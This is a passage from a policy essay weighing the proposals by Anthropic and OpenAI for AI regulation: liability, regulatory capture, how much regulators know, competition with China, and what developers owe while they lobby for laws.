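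Legal liability has a similar limit, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with a new law, but neither thinks liability can ensure safety by itself.

The two companies have responded differently to actual bills. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and a way to shut models down, while Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. Anthropic then supported all three of the state laws that passed, and in 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a plan in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 and instead asked California to accept compliance with comparable European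 or federal rules. Brockman also helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that set out in 2025 to defeat Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. He gave the money personally, not on OpenAI's behalf, but the donation is hard to reconcile with his call for binding limits a year later.

### Who would write the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing it by spreading fear. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the outside auditors Amodei wants would come from a movement that shares money and personal ties with his company. The Blaze makes the more familiar economic point that large firms can absorb compliance costs and influence the standards more easily than new firms can.

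If compliance costs $50 million a year, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one earning $500 million. A rule that applies only to frontier models would spare most small companies, because few could afford to train one. It could still discourage a company that was close to doing so, though the government could reduce this effect by paying for the tests.

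The terms Amodei asks for don't look much like an attempt at regulatory capture. A company trying to protect itself would want one weak federal law that overrode state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. He wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz reports, and that liability should stay. However, in October somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. A senior Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state laws, according to UA.News. That suggests the draft may have left the states less power than Amodei's essay proposed.

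The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture takes years and happens mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are wary of the industry. His argument is reassuring about how Congress might pass a bill, but much less so about what happens afterwards, because Amodei would leave an agency to set the capability thresholds, license the testers and decide when to lengthen the wait. Few people outside the industry will follow those decisions closely.

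The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei takes as a model, had delegated much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. After two crashes, it grounded the aircraft for 20 months, which no airline or rival manufacturer had the power to do. Even a partly captured regulator was therefore better than none, though it acted too late to save the people on those two flights. An AI regulator may not get a chance to correct its mistakes after a disaster, so it is more important that AI companies neither choose nor pay their own testers.

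Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off, Freedom Bunker reports. Amodei does say that any decision to block a model should follow a defined process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Courts could also review such decisions. Lifland expects such judgements to be contested whatever the process, but would still rather have the government make them than trust companies to weigh the public's risk against their own benefit.

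### Whether officials can know enough in time

Amodei admits that regulators often lack the information they need. In June he compared Congress to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He thought the government's first steps were at least a year behind the technology. His own list of proposals was incomplete within five months, so a statute that copied it in detail would have needed amending before it took effect.

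Legislators can partly address this problem by choosing rules that require little knowledge. A waiting period applies whether or not anyone has worked out what is wrong with a new model, and it gives people time to look. Capability thresholds require much more expertise, most of which is inside the companies. Embedded evaluators and compulsory incident reports would give officials some of it.

The legal default also matters when officials can't reach a decision. If a company may proceed unless the agency objects, a slow agency lets everything through. If the company must wait for permission, the same agency stops everything, including models that would have done a lot of good. Makers of new airliners must wait for permission because an unsafe aircraft does much more harm than a late one. The same reasoning seems right for a model that might escape control, but not for every routine update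 to a chatbot.

Politics may delay a law longer than ignorance does. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). But Trump has rejected calls for regulation, so a federal law before 2029 needs either his agreement or many Republican votes, since overriding his veto takes two thirds of both houses. In September Amodei warned that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to 12 months. Because passing laws takes time, he concluded that companies should set standards together in the meantime, as quoted in the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. This would again mean relying on voluntary agreements, despite their weaknesses.

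### China and the limits of a domestic law

An American law binds only companies under U.S. jurisdiction. If it slows those companies while Chinese developers continue, it may only change who builds dangerous AI first. Trump expressed this worry when he said "whoever wins AI wins."

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries gain nothing by giving up safety rules to stay ahead. He doubts that deregulation produces a lasting lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also disputes the claim that rules slow innovation, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that environmental standards helped to create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. Finally, he questions whether moving fast makes a country safer. He thinks it makes dangerous abilities available to everyone and ends with countries deploying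 systems they cannot control.

His last point is the strongest, because being first has little value if the winner can't control what it has built. The shrinking gap could support either side. It shows that a country would be giving up safety rules for a lead that might last only months, but someone who fears China will see a small gap as a reason to hurry. His car example is consistent with Rozendaal and Vollebergh's finding that binding emissions standards led to clean-technology patents. But carmakers could invent ways to meet those standards, whereas a waiting period mostly adds delay. OpenAI's suggested test of whether people can monitor a model is more like an emissions standard, since a company could pass it sooner by inventing better monitoring.

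The law would determine how much of its lead the United States gives up. Amodei puts the lead at 6 to 12 months at most. If Lifland is right that a 60 to 90 day wait delays very capable AI by 3.5 to 5 months, the wait would use up about 30% to 80% of that lead, assuming Chinese developers did not slow down. They would probably slow down somewhat, because they learn from American models, in some cases by training their own models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. Amodei wants to lengthen the lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and by preventing the theft of models.

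His estimates suggest that these measures matter a great deal to his plan. He wrote in September that slowing down enough to gain "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. But a year or two is longer than a lead of 6 to 12 months. So unless export controls work very well, even the slowdown he wants would need China to slow down too.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any plausible lead would last. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume research but go as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland and Amodei mainly disagree about how long safety research needs. Hubinger admits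 that there is no plan for aligning superintelligence, which supports the longer estimate, though nobody has good evidence for a particular number of years.

The early signs from China were poor. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep an American monopoly. But the American and Chinese governments agreed later that month to hold talks about AI, which leaves some room for negotiation.

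A domestic law would still be useful. A president who has no legal power to restrain American developers can't credibly promise China that they will slow down. A country that already has inspectors inside its companies can also offer to exchange what they find. The United States restricted CFCs in spray cans nine years before the treaty. Lifland thinks a domestic law would not be enough, but he supports Amodei's first three principles and calls the waiting period a good first step.

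### What a developer owes while it asks for a law

A developer that calls for a law may think it has done its duty and can go on building until the law is passed. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defended something like this in *It's Not My Fault* (2005), an essay on climate change. He imagined driving a car that burns a lot of petrol on a Sunday, just for fun. His drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming, which will be just as bad if he stays at home. He tested many moral principles and found none that showed the drive to be wrong. He concluded that governments have the duty to solve the problem, and that citizens should press them to do it but could still enjoy a Sunday drive while campaigning to make it illegal.

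The argument depends on the driver being one of more than a billion, whereas a frontier developer is one of a handful. In the earlier example of four developers whose systems each had a 1% chance of escaping control, one developer's precautions removed about a fifth of the total danger. A single drive could not flood a city, but one uncontrolled AI system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Rivals also pay close attention to what a frontier developer does, while nobody notices when one driver decides not to drive.

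But a large developer has a heavier duty than a driver to press for a law, because a driver has only one vote, while Anthropic can write a bill, promise it "substantial financial backing" and explain to legislators what its unreleased models can do. Such a company could not meet this duty with an essay alone. It would have to support actual bills, ask for the same terms in private as in public, and give officials evidence even when publishing it would help competitors. Anthropic's support for three state laws counts in its favour, though its leaked draft raises doubts. OpenAI published its perplexity figures at some commercial risk, but it has not said who should enforce the limits it wants.

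A developer's voluntary measures can also make a law less likely. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, citizens have to spend time and money to get a law passed, and firms can restrain themselves just enough that campaigning isn't worthwhile. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 4. If firms voluntarily provide restraint worth a little over 6, the law would add less than 4, so nobody campaigns. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found that American firms cut their toxic emissions more when environmental groups had more members, which suggests that the threat of regulation drove the cuts.

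In this example the public does no worse than it would by campaigning, because it avoids the cost of a campaign. But that depends on the firms staying restrained after the threat has passed. Anthropic withdrew its 2023 pause pledge once competition made it expensive, and nothing in the White House Accord could stop a company from withdrawing too. Voluntary measures are therefore most useful if they make a law easier to pass, for example by showing that a waiting period is workable. They do harm if legislators take them as a sign that the problem is under control. Amodei's warning that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies helps prevent that, provided Anthropic's lobbyists repeat it to legislators.

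A developer should also follow the rule it recommends as far as competition allows. Anthropic waits 14 days but wants Congress to require 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company may lengthen its own wait over time. A company can consistently ask for a rule that it would follow only if its rivals did too, just as someone can favour higher taxes without paying extra. But Anthropic could probably wait longer already. If a new model makes research 20% faster, a 90-day wait sets research back about 15 days, much less than the six weeks by which Anthropic chose to delay pretraining. If the model doubles the speed of research, the same wait sets it back 45 days for each generation of models, which would be much harder for a company to accept alone.

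If a developer's next system would be unacceptably dangerous whatever its rivals did, calling for a law does not excuse building it. A chemical company that believed its new plant might poison a city could not justify opening it by saying it had asked for stricter safety laws. Altman came close to accepting this at the United Nations Security Council in September, when he said that developers should not train an AI system unless they can make a strong case that it will remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. A developer can apply that test to its own systems without waiting for Congress, but it would first have to say what counts as a strong case and let someone else judge whether it has made one.
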